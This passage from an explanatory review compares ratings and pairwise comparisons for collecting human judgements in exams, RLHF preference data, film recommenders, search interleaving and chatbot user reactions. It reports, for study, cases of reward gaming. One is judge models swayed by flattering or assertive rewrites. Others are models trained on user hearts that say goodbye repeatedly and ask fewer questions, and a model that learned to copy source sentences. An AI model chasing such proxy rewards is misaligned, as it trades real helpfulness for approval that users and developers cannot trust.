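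However, the bias raised ratings of some competencies more than others, in line with a general picture of the ideal employee, so comparison doesn't cancel it completely. Brown and colleagues suggest that forced choice works because it makes people differentiate more finely between behaviours. When they added a term for the shared bias to their statistical model of the ratings, the scores also became more valid and the raters agreed better.

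The clearest effect of leniency comes from a simulation by Narimanzadeh and colleagues, in which 100 raters judged 512 items, such as online comments. Each rater either compared two comments or labelled a single comment as toxic or not, and the majority of three raters decided each label. In line with the algebra, comparisons did better relative to majority votes the more the raters' thresholds for toxicity differed, but the two methods did equally well for the same number of judgements when the raters instead differed more in how toxic they found each comment.

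The simulation shows that the cancellation can matter, but its design favours comparisons. It defines a comment as toxic if it is more toxic than average, so comparisons aren't disadvantaged by lacking a natural zero. It also tests comparisons against yes-or-no votes, which hold much less information than scores from 1 to 7. Narimanzadeh and colleagues also collected judgements from real people about how much disagreement there was in 41 Twitter conversations, but only as comparisons, so these data can't show whether comparing works better than rating.

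### When the two formats disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found that people's ratings often didn't predict their choices, though they should if rating and comparing measured the same thing. They collected judgements on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open language model. Crowd workers either scored single responses from 1 to 7 or chose the better response in a pair, with the option of calling the two equal. Bansal and colleagues then checked whether the higher-scoring response also won the comparison.

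According to the paper's text, the formats disagreed on 58% of the pairs that people judged and 59.4% of those that GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, judged. The tables swap the two figures. Either way, the disagreement rate includes every pair in which one format produced a tie and the other a winner.

Bansal and colleagues also used different crowd workers for each format, 13 for ratings and 13 for comparisons, so their result mixes the effect of the format with ordinary disagreement between people. Zhao and colleagues describe the study as showing that the formats disagree even when the same annotators use both, but only GPT-3.5-Turbo used both.

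Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, did have the same people use both formats. They recruited 33 annotators through a graduate course and gave them an hour of training. Each annotator rated the responses in 40 pairs from 1 to 5 and compared the same pairs at a different time. The studies' results divide as follows:

| Ratings and comparisons of the same pair | Different people (Bansal and colleagues) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (Bansal and colleagues) | Same people (Dsouza and Kovatchev) |
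|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 40.6% | 42.0% | 60% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% | 28% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% | 12% |

In Bansal and colleagues' study, ties account for about three-quarters of the disagreement between human ratings and human comparisons. Only the ratings tied in 27.5% of the pairs, and only the comparisons tied in 17.5%. Ties in the ratings are unsurprising, since about 80% of the responses scored 5, 6 or 7.

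The two formats aren't equivalent even when ties are set aside. People's answers matched on only 40.6% of the pairs, and 33% would have matched by chance, given how often each format produced ties and wins. The judgements seem to have been very noisy in both formats.

Dsouza and Kovatchev's results are more reassuring, because changing the format led to fewer contradictions than changing the person. The same person picked opposite winners in the two formats 12% of the time. Two different people picked opposite winners 19% of the time when both made comparisons, and their ratings implied opposite winners 14% of the time.

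Dsouza and Kovatchev also found no advantage for comparisons in how well people agreed. Agreement beyond chance was 0.38 for choices derived from ratings and 0.40 for direct choices. Leniency has little effect on either figure, so this is mainly a test of discrimination, and the gap is much smaller than in the painting experiment. Part of the reason may be that the two studies count ties differently. Dsouza and Kovatchev use a weighted κ, which treats a tie against a win as a smaller disagreement than two opposite choices.

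On the original scales, agreement was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons that included how much better the winner was. Agreement on ratings was slightly higher even though leniency could have lowered it. However, the two figures aren't fairly comparable. People can agree on ratings partly because the responses to some prompts are obviously better than the responses to others, whereas a comparison involves only two responses to the same prompt.

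Bansal and colleagues also found that the format people use to judge responses affects which reward model looks better. They trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its comparisons, used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca, and measured how often the picks beat responses from an older OpenAI model. When people judged by comparing, the win rate rose by 11.2 percentage points with the comparison-trained model and by 5.3 with the rating-trained one. When people judged by rating, it rose by 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively.

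All the training data came from a single model, so comparisons could not have helped by cancelling differences in leniency between raters. The experiment is also a reason to be cautious about any study that tests a format with that same format. Comparisons and ratings may favor slightly different qualities, in which case each will appear to work best when the test uses the same format.

### Judge models

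Comparisons can also pick up differences that shouldn't count. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four open judge models from the Llama and Qwen families. They took pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, and recorded which response each judge preferred. They then instructed another model to rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. The rewritten response won in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the two responses, and in about 9% when they scored each response from 1 to 7.

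Leniency does not affect this result, because each judge's choices and scores are compared with its own earlier ones. The algebra suggests that rounding could explain the gap. Suppose two equally good responses would both make an impression of 6.1 on a judge, but an assertive tone adds 0.2 to one of them, raising it to 6.3. Both round to a score of 6, so the ratings tie. In a direct comparison the assertive response wins, because the 0.2 is the only difference between them.

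Tripathi and colleagues found this pattern in a separate test with 400 prompts whose formatting instructions a program could check. When two responses followed all the instructions and differed only in style, the judges gave them identical scores in 85–93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons. A tie was the right answer, so scoring did better. But frequent ties also make scores hard to flip, since style can sway a judge without changing the score.

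Ties probably explain some of the gap between 35% and 9%, but not all of it. If about 74% of the MT-Bench pairs had tied scores that the rewriting didn't change, then 9% of all pairs would be about 35% of the rest, and the two formats would be equally easy to sway. Ties were probably less common than that, because the MT-Bench responses came from models as different as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, so many of them must have differed clearly in quality.

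A further test supports the view that scoring is more robust. Tripathi and colleagues paired a response that followed every instruction with one that broke one, two or three of them. Before any change of style, judges usually identified the better response in both formats. When the researchers made the worse response more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that response broke only one or two instructions, while scoring stayed about as accurate as before. Ties can't explain this difference, because tied scores counted as failures.

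The weakness could affect public rankings of language models. Tripathi and colleagues made the responses of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive and had the judges evaluate them again. The three models climbed considerably in the comparison-based ranking and moved less in the score-based one.

Comparisons did much better in a study of advice. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) wanted to teach language models when to comfort people and when to challenge them. They had a human-written reply for each situation and needed judge models to assess how closely a new reply matched its approach. The criteria were how comforting or challenging each reply was, and how far it respected the facts and the choices of the person seeking advice.

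Two judge models, Gemma and Qwen, assessed six replies in each of 300 situations. Their preferences among the six replies correlated at 0.36 when they scored each reply separately on the two qualities, and at 0.71 when they compared each reply directly with the human one. Choices based on comparisons also matched the majority of human rankings 73% of the time, compared with 63–69% for choices based on separate scores.

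Cancelling out a judge's leniency can't explain this gain either. Kumar and colleagues measured how each judge rated a reply relative to the other replies for the same situation, so a judge that was harsh about everything would have got the same result. More likely, the judges could see a difference from the human reply more reliably than they could place either reply on a scale. The comparisons also averaged two passes, with the replies in opposite orders. If the 0.71 reflects that average, a single pass would correlate at about 0.55, which is still well above 0.36.

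The advantage depended on the trait. When the two judges scored each reply's overall quality on its own, their scores already correlated at 0.59 for replies from the same model and 0.78 for replies from different models, so comparing had less room to improve agreement. Kumar and colleagues also trained one model on replies selected for quality by comparison and another on replies selected by separate scores. Judged truthfulness improved by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale for both models. Perhaps judge models have a clearer standard for scoring quality than for scoring comfort.

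### Leniency or finer discrimination

Comparing cancels a rater's leniency, which could distort the ratings in both the gesture study and the workplace studies. This may account for much of the gain in the gesture study and some of the gain in the workplace studies. In the painting and advice experiments, it can explain at most a small part of the gain, because leniency could affect those results only through rounding. Finer discrimination better explains the gain in those two experiments, along with the much larger number of judgements in the painting experiment.

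This matters because finer discrimination is less clearly a benefit than removing leniency, which has nothing to do with the items. Finer discrimination gives more weight to every difference between two items, including an assertive tone. It can even raise agreement for the wrong reason, because judges who all like assertive answers will agree more often once they have to choose between two answers of equal quality. Higher agreement is therefore good evidence for comparing only if there is an independent check on which item is better, such as Tripathi and colleagues' formatting rules or the exam candidates' other results.

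To separate the two effects, an experimenter could have the same people rate and compare the same items, spending equal time on each. The experimenter would then test the raw ratings, the ratings minus each person's average, and the comparisons against the same independent measure. Any improvement of the adjusted ratings over the raw ones would come from removing leniency, and any further improvement with the comparisons would come from comparing itself. Benton and Gallacher's exam study came closest to this design.

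## Evidence from preference data for language models

Companies that train language models have collected far more comparisons than exam researchers have, including over a million in a single dataset. They often chose comparisons for reasons that had little to do with how people use rating scales.

### Why developers chose comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave consistency as their main reason for using comparisons instead of scores. Their raters watched two short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and either picked the better one, called them equal, or said they couldn't compare them. Christiano and colleagues write that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially for the robots, but they give no figures.

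"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested comparisons against scores, using a program as the rater. The program knew the true reward for each clip and either reported that number or identified which clip had the higher one. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the exact numbers were hard to learn. On the Atari games, neither format was consistently better. A program that always reports the true reward has no leniency, so this experiment can't show whether comparing corrects for differences between people's scales.

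An appendix to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives a first-hand account of problems with ratings. An earlier version of the project had asked raters to score text from 1 to 10. Two good raters would often put the texts in roughly the same order but use different scales, so the scores needed normalising. Many scores could also cluster around 7 and 8, so a careless rater could easily escape detection by giving similar numbers.

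Scores also drifted, because raters adjusted to the new text as the model changed. Suppose a response that earned a 7 at the start would earn only a 5 once the rater is used to better ones. A later 7 is then a better response than an early 7, but a reward model trained on the raw scores would treat them as equal. A rater who compares two responses side by side applies the same standard to both.

Ziegler and colleagues therefore asked raters to pick the best of four responses. The raters still disagreed a lot. On summaries of Reddit posts, two raters picked the same summary 46% of the time and two of the researchers did so 61% of the time, against 25% by chance. The trained model also learned to copy whole sentences from the original post. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters looked for copied text as a quick way to check accuracy. If so, comparing responses removed each rater's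 personal scale but not their use of this shortcut, and training then rewarded the model for copying.

Later projects mostly gave other reasons or relied on earlier work. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, support their choice of comparisons in a footnote citing a paper on evaluating chatbots. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked raters to rank four to nine responses at a time because it was faster. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open language models, says the developers chose comparisons mainly to get a wider variety of prompts.

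For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wanted an intuitive task and largely let raters decide what "helpful" meant. They note that LaMDA, a dialogue model from the same period, relied on absolute ratings rather than comparisons.

Several of these projects measured how often people agreed, but only on comparisons. Two raters agreed 72% of the time in Stiennon and colleagues' training data and 73% in Ouyang and colleagues' project. Raters and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time in Bai and colleagues' project. Chance agreement would be 50%. Leniency can't cause these disagreements, so they must come from noise or taste. The figures don't show whether people would have agreed less on absolute ratings.

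### Strength of preference brings back the scale

Most of these projects recorded more than which output a rater preferred. Ouyang and colleagues had raters score responses from 1 to 7 before ranking them. Stiennon and colleagues had raters use a nine-point scale to show how confident they were that one summary was better. *Llama 2*'s raters said whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Lambert notes that developers still often keep ratings alongside comparisons.

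A label such as "significantly better" is a rating of the difference between two responses. A rater's leniency cancels out of that difference, but raters can still differ in how widely they spread their ratings, so one person's "slightly better" may be another's "significantly better". Stiennon and colleagues allowed for this when selecting high-confidence judgements to test their reward models on. They calculated a separate confidence cut-off for each rater, above which that rater's choices should match the researchers' 80% of the time.

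*Llama 2* used strength in training as well. The usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. *Llama 2* subtracts a margin inside the brackets, which is larger when the rater reported a stronger preference. If the chosen response leads by 1, the usual loss is 0.31. With a margin of 1 it is 0.69, so training pushes the two scores further apart. A rater who says "significantly better" freely will therefore have more influence on the scores than a cautious rater who makes the same choices.

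Strength labels still contain useful information. *Llama 2*'s helpfulness reward model matched the raters' choices on 80.7% of the pairs where they rated one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% of the pairs where they rated the difference negligible or were unsure. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons with the weakest level of preference and weighted the rest equally. This avoids most of the scale problem but also discards most of the information in the labels.

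### How the loss pools raters

The usual loss for training a reward model depends on the prompt, the two responses and which one the rater preferred, with no term for who the rater was. A rater's leniency therefore has no effect, as expected from the algebra, but the model is also trained as if one person had made everyone's choices.

Suppose many people compare responses A and B, and a share p of them choose A. If A's score is higher by g, the average loss is

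−p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(g))

The reward model's loss is smallest when σ(g) = p, where g is the gap between its scores for A and B and p is the share of the pool's choices that favour A. A 64% share gives a gap of about 0.58, whether everyone leans slightly towards A or two stable groups have opposite preferences.

The split is also a share of comparisons rather than of people. At one stage of Bai and colleagues' project, roughly 20 raters had supplied about 80% of the data. Suppose there are 100 raters, and the 20 who supply 80% of the comparisons pick the longer of two otherwise equal responses 70% of the time, while the other 80 pick it 40% of the time. The longer response then wins 64% of all comparisons (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40%). The reward model learns to score longer responses higher, although four out of five raters usually prefer shorter ones.

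Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. When such a model's scores implied that people would prefer a response 80% of the time, they did so about 80% of the time. A model can be well calibrated to a pool of people in this way without describing any particular person in it.

The formula also treats all raters as equally decisive. Christiano and colleagues changed it to allow for careless answers by assuming that raters choose at random 10% of the time. The chance of picking A becomes 0.9σ(g) + 0.05, which never rises above 95% however much better A is. This keeps an occasional slip from affecting the scores too much. But the 10% applies to every rater, so careful and careless raters' answers count equally.

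Developers can separate two sets of choices when they know that the sets follow different criteria. *Llama 2* uses separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two can conflict. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. Differences in personal taste are harder to handle because they are unlabeled.

It is hard to tell how much taste differs within these pools. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices by the group they hadn't seen, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices they had trained on. The small drop suggests the groups had similar tastes. However, Ouyang and colleagues had selected these raters partly for agreeing with the researchers' own rankings, and random groups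 should resemble each other even if individuals differ. Ouyang and colleagues say their method aligns the model with a specific group of people, mostly their raters and researchers, and not with human values in general.

Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common answer from three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Random error alone would produce a similar increase. If everyone, including the researchers, picked the better summary 83% of the time, two people would agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three would agree with a researcher 78% of the time. But stable differences in taste could give the same result, and telling the two apart requires asking the same person about the same pair again.

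Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one judgement per pair, to cover as many pairs as possible. They also found that leaving out the raters who agreed least with others didn't make the reward model more accurate.

### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset that is the closest the field has come to a direct test. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses and first rated each response on a five-point scale, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness and several other qualities. They then said which response was slightly better, better or much better, and explained why. They could also mark both responses as invalid, but they could not choose a tie.

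NVIDIA asked for three to five annotators per pair. Preferences for one response were recorded as negative numbers and preferences for the other as positive numbers. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart. For training, they also dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

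Agreement on the strength and direction of preferences was 0.489 before this cleaning and 0.878 after it, on a scale where 0 is chance. Wang and colleagues note that 0.878 is higher than the 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings. But removing annotations that disagree is bound to raise agreement, so the higher figure isn't evidence that people agree more when they compare. The cleaning removes many real differences in taste along with the mistakes.

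The difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated with the preference at 0.90. We would expect this from the algebra, because the same people rated both responses and their leniency cancels out of the difference. Raters who score two responses side by side therefore supply a comparison even if nobody asks for one. The correlation may be slightly inflated, because annotators chose a preference right after rating and may have wanted their answers to match. When Dsouza and Kovatchev had people use the two formats at different times, the answers matched on only 60% of pairs.

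Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5% still showed an overall preference for one response. Wang and colleagues plausibly take this as evidence that comparing separates responses more finely than a five-point scale does, but their procedure could also produce many such preferences by chance. It keeps the three most similar answers for each pair. If annotators who see no difference choose at random between the two "slightly better" options, those three answers all agree 25% of the time with three annotators and 62.5% of the time with four. With five, they always agree, so the pair always shows a preference. The 45.5% is therefore weak evidence unless we know how often random choices would have had the same result.

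A better test is whether the preferences help train a reward model. Wang and colleagues trained several reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, some using regression to predict the ratings directly and others using the Bradley-Terry loss. They evaluated the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
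|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, winner only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Regression, then Bradley-Terry with strength as a weight | 93.7 |
| The same, plus extrapolation | 94.1 |

The weighted version multiplies the loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of preference, so a "much better" pair counts as much as three "slightly better" ones. Unlike a margin, a weight doesn't require a particular distance between the two scores.

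The best Bradley-Terry model trained only on preferences did about as well as regression. The difference of 0.3 points amounts to roughly nine tasks and could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data doesn't matter much so long as training uses all the information in it. The models that learned only which response won did worse, at 91.5. Benton and Gallacher found a similar drop when they reduced exam marks to wins and losses.

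RewardBench tests models by comparison, and Bansal and colleagues' experiment suggested that a format does better when the test also uses it. Comparisons still gained no clear advantage here, so the result is somewhat more favourable to ratings than it first appears.

Combining the two kinds of data helped a little. Training on ratings first and then on weighted preferences gave a score of 93.7, so the preferences probably contained information that was missing from the ratings. A further step raised the score to 94.1 without more human judgements, by pushing the model further in the direction that training on preferences had moved it.

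Early in the project, Wang and colleagues also tried converting the ratings into preferences, but found these comparatively poor for Bradley-Terry training. Benton and Gallacher's pseudo-comparisons, by contrast, had worked about as well as real comparisons. Their markers could award up to 40 marks, while NVIDIA's annotators used a five-point scale, on which responses of different quality often tie.

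### What the NVIDIA test leaves out

Differences in annotators' leniency could do little harm in this experiment. The regression model trained on absolute scores, and a harsh group of annotators could have scored a pair 2 and 1 where a generous group would have given 4 and 3. But the same group judged both responses to a prompt, so its harshness never put the worse response ahead. The reward model had no information about who rated each response, and harsh and generous groups should roughly balance out over thousands of prompts, as long as neither tended to get a particular kind of prompt. RewardBench tested only the order of two responses to the same prompt.

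The result would probably be different if a different person had rated each response. The difference between the two scores would then include the difference in the raters' leniency, as with the three essays in the first section. So the NVIDIA data show that ratings can match comparisons when the same person rates both responses, but not that single ratings from different users would work as well for a developer.

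Ratings also keep an absolute standard that comparisons lose. Wang and colleagues report that the regression model's scores usually stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The best Bradley-Terry model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7, and are meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. They therefore recommend the regression model for filtering training data, where a developer may want to reject every response below a fixed standard, and Bradley-Terry models for RLHF, which depends mainly on ranking responses correctly.

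### Whether raters stay the same

Raters' scales and tastes change over time, though the discussion so far has treated them as fixed. Ziegler and colleagues saw scores drift, and Stiennon and colleagues checked for a similar drift in comparisons. In most batches, they included some pairs that set a summary from an early model against one written by a person. If raters' tastes were changing, the share choosing the human summary should have changed too, but it stayed about the same. This suggests that the group's tastes were stable, though individuals could still have drifted in opposite directions.

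Ratings appear to have larger problems in other datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, and some use a wider range of it than others. Research from April 2026 found that removing inconsistent annotators moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. A shift that large matters a great deal to anyone using the average to measure quality. It matters much less for ranking if every response moves by the same amount, so it would be more useful to know how much the order of the responses changed.

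Comparisons can also be unstable when raters have no firm preference. In choice blindness experiments from March 2026, researchers swapped annotators' choices, and the annotators didn't notice. Comparing cancels leniency only if the rater has a preference to report, and someone who accepts the opposite of their own choice may have chosen almost at random. But they may also have had a real preference and forgotten it, so missing the swap doesn't prove that the first choice was random.

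One hypothesis that would connect these findings is that judgements depend on the rater's state at the time, such as how tired they are or what they have just read. According to the algebra, a good mood that improves both impressions equally cancels out of a comparison, as Thurstone saw. Tiredness that makes someone less careful doesn't cancel, because it lowers their decisiveness. A change of taste doesn't cancel either, as when a rater who has just read ten long answers starts to prefer short ones.

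Developers could test this by showing raters the same pairs early and late in a session, randomly swapping the left and right responses and varying the order of pairs between raters. The raters would also score each response separately at both times. If only the level of the scores changed, the rater's state would be affecting leniency, and comparing responses would remove that effect. If late choices became less consistent but still favoured the same responses overall, the raters would have become less decisive, and more judgements per pair would help. If the favoured responses changed, collecting more judgements at the end of long sessions would only measure the tired raters' preferences more precisely.

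## Evidence from users of live systems

A developer who pays raters can decide who judges what, but users of a live system choose what to watch, search for or ask, and whether to react at all. A user who rarely clicks thumbs up may be harsh, or may just ask harder questions. Averaging over many users won't separate the two, because that would require assigning items to people at random.

### Film ratings

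Recommender systems, which predict what each customer will like, had this problem long before chatbots did. Between 1999 and 2005, Netflix collected more than 100 million ratings of one to five stars from about 480,000 customers. It used them for a public contest to predict ratings more accurately. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe the approach behind their winning entries, which splits a rating into four parts:

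rating = overall average + film effect + user effect + interaction

The user effect represents how leniently a person rates films. The interaction represents the person's taste, which the model estimates by matching a film's features, such as the amount of action, with the person's interest in them. In the paper's example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets half a star more than average, and a critical user called Joe gives 0.3 stars less than most people. Before considering taste, the model predicts that Joe will give *Titanic* 3.9 stars.

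Koren and Bell report in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering* that user effects had a standard deviation of 0.41 stars and film effects 0.48. The corresponding variances are 0.17 and 0.23, so leniency accounted for about 42% of the two combined, compared with about 12% for the British medical examiners. Both variances are small compared with what the models couldn't explain. The contest's winners included interactions in their models and still had a typical error of almost 0.86 stars, which is a variance of about 0.73. Much of the variation in ratings therefore comes from inconsistency, or from tastes that nobody managed to predict.

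The user effect also reflects more than leniency, because people choose which films to rate. Koren and Bell found that knowing which films a user had rated improved predictions even without using the number of stars. Suppose someone rates only horror films and gives each one a star more than other people do. An analyst can't tell from the ratings whether this person is lenient or loves horror and avoids everything else, so subtracting the extra star as leniency might remove real enjoyment. When the analyst compares this person's ratings of two horror films to see which they prefer, the extra star cancels, so its origin doesn't matter.

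An account's leniency can also change. Koren and colleagues let the user effect vary over time, since someone who used to give an average film four stars may now give it three. They suggest that people's scales drift, that people rate films relative to others they have rated recently, and that members of a household may share an account. Two ratings from one account therefore don't always come from the same person with the same leniency.

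*An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences* (Freund, Iyer and colleagues, 2003) describes an earlier algorithm, RankBoost, which avoids estimating leniency. It uses only the order in which each viewer placed films, because viewers often express the same preferences with completely different ranges of scores. To recommend films to a new user, Alice, RankBoost turns other viewers' ratings into simple rules, such as whether a certain viewer liked a film more than *Casablanca*. A rule can abstain on films that the viewer hasn't rated. RankBoost then looks for a weighted combination of rules that puts the films Alice has already rated in order with as few mistakes as possible.

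RankBoost clearly beat nearest-neighbour and regression methods on a public set of film ratings. The experiment changed the algorithm as well as the data, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from ignoring the scores. RankBoost also gives more weight to viewers whose preferences help to predict a given viewer's, whereas a pooled Bradley-Terry model fits one order for everybody.

### Search engines

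Search engines can collect comparisons without asking users questions. Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims (2008), in *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?*, tested this on the search engine of a large online archive of scientific papers. They deliberately made the rankings worse, so they knew which version was better. In one series, they ignored the structure of the papers' records, and then also shuffled the top results. In the other, they swapped two results near the top with lower ones, and then swapped four.

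One study of a search engine for papers first looked at eight absolute measures of behaviour, including the number of clicks, how often people reworded a search and how often they left without clicking. None reliably reflected the quality of the rankings with the amount of traffic available. Such measures are hard to interpret, because someone who clicks once may have found the right paper immediately or may have given up. People also differ in how much they click. Assigning them to rankings at random stops these differences from favouring one ranking on average, but the differences still add noise.

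Radlinski and colleagues then tried two tests with a paired design adapted from sensory analysis, the field of taste tests that had drawn Bradley to comparisons. Both tests used interleaving and gave accurate and consistent results. *Interleaved Online Testing in Large Scale Systems* describes how a search engine using this method merges two rankings into a single list that every user sees, then credits each click to the ranking that supplied the result.

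One common way to merge the lists resembles picking teams for a game. Suppose ranking A lists papers P, Q, R and S in that order, and ranking B lists R, P, T and Q. In each round, a coin toss decides which ranking picks first, and each adds its highest paper that isn't already on the list. If A wins the first toss and B the second, the user sees this:

| Place on the page | Paper | Picked by |
|---|---|---|
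| 1 | P | A |
| 2 | R | B |
| 3 | T | B |
| 4 | Q | A |

The user doesn't know which ranking picked which paper. If they click R and T, B wins this search by two clicks to none. The experimenter repeats this over thousands of searches and counts which ranking wins more often. A user who clicks on everything or on nothing gives neither ranking an advantage. The difficulty of the search also cancels out, because both rankings are for the same query.

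Interleaving needs far less data than an A/B test, which shows the two rankings to separate groups of users. Chapelle and colleagues (2012) compared five A/B tests with the corresponding interleaving experiments and found that the A/B tests needed 145 times as much data to reach statistical significance. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports a 60-fold gain in sensitivity over A/B tests across ten online shopping experiments. Its interleaving results also correlated highly with the A/B results, so the two methods were measuring related things.

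A simple model gives an idea of how much of this comes from removing variation between users. Let L be the variance in clicking that comes from differences between users and their searches, and N the variance of the remaining noise. If T users are split evenly into two groups, the difference between the groups' averages has a variance of 4(L + N)/T. If every user responds to both versions instead, L cancels and the variance is 2N/T. The A/B test therefore needs this many times as many users:

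2 × (1 + L/N)

If L is four times N, an A/B test needs ten times as many users. For it to need 145 times as many, L would have to be about 71 times N, or nearly 99% of the total variance. Clicks are erratic, so a share that high is hard to believe, and the gain probably has another source as well.

Interleaving is probably more sensitive because it makes the two rankings' results compete for clicks. Suppose ranking A puts the best paper first and ranking B puts it third. In an A/B test, users of both rankings may find the paper and click on it once, so the number of clicks is the same. In the merged list, the paper always comes from A, so A is credited with the click. As in the painting experiment, comparing can detect finer differences as well as cancel leniency.

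Random assignment already keeps leniency from biasing an A/B test, so interleaving mainly makes the result more precise. But leniency can bias the reactions a developer collects from users who chose their own prompts.

### What a reward model learns from reactions

Developers can't merge two chatbot responses the way they merge two lists of results, but they can record users' reactions to single responses and train a reward model to predict them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, using the heart, or "love", reactions that people give the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart, but 10% of the million examples in their dataset had one. Each example contained up to ten turns of the conversation, the latest prompt, the response and whether the user had given it a heart.

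The examples don't explicitly measure the user's leniency, but the conversations contain many clues to it. Users tended to give hearts in personal writing, recommendations and emotional conversations with the chatbot, and often when saying goodbye. A reward model can therefore predict hearts partly by recognising the kind of user, or that the conversation is about to end.

A reward model that adds the same bonus to every response in an emotional conversation does no harm. Han and colleagues' training procedure generated four responses to the same prompt and picked the best, so a constant bonus would cancel. The bonus becomes a problem when it depends on cues in the response itself.

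For example, suppose people seeking companionship give hearts to 0.4% of messages and people seeking homework help give them to 0.04%, whatever the response. The two groups receive the same number of messages, and the chatbot uses emoji in half of its messages to the first group and a tenth of its messages to the second. Messages with emoji then get hearts 0.34% of the time, and those without get them 0.17% of the time. Emoji appear to double the rate of hearts, although they have no effect on anyone. A reward model that sees the whole conversation could learn to attribute the difference to the type of user instead, but nothing in the training labels guarantees that it will.

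Something similar may have happened with the word "bye". Messages containing it were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, plausibly because satisfied users react at the end of a conversation. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted hearts, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety:

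| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from live users | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The model with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye in consecutive turns. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and their helpfulness scores fell by about 4% and 16%. Their tone became more cheerful, which users may have liked, so the false clue may not explain all the extra hearts.

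Because Han and colleagues assigned users to the three models at random, differences in leniency shouldn't have favoured one of them. But their significance tests treated every prompt as independent, although one enthusiastic user can send many prompts and give many hearts. At a baseline rate of 0.1%, a million prompts per model would produce about 1,000 hearts for the baseline and 1,097 for the middle model. If clustering within users raised the variance by just 20%, that difference would no longer be significant at the 5% level, though the 28% increase would remain comfortably significant.

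Han and colleagues chose hearts because people who gave them to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. An increase of ten percentage points in that share went with 8% higher odds of staying. Good responses may have brought people back, but leniency could also explain the link, since enthusiastic people may both give more hearts and stay longer. Han and colleagues controlled for factors such as the number of prompts people sent on the first day, but two people who send the same number can still differ in enthusiasm.

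The reward model's average scores for ten chatbots had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts those chatbots received in live tests. All ten had answered the same 10,000 prompts, so the mix of users and topics was the same for each. This correlation makes the reward model useful for forecasting how many hearts a new chatbot will get, but it is weaker evidence that a response with a higher score is a better answer.

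*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of language models in a live chat product, describes more of these problems. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by detecting the use instead of the quality of the response. Reward models' scores also depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. A happy user may approve of whatever comes next, a kind of leniency that lasts for one conversation.

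Timing also distorted the reactions. Users often gave no thumbs up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, then gave one to the final answer. A reward model trained on these reactions favoured long answers over useful questions. The developers had found that predicted reactions gave similar results to their preference-based reward model when comparing whole models. After a failed experiment, however, they decided against training directly on the predicted reactions, and now use them only as an additional score when ranking candidate responses. *CharacterFlywheel* documents how reactions differ between uses and moments, not how lenient each person is, though these differences will overlap if different people use the product for different things.

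### Real pairs and constructed pairs

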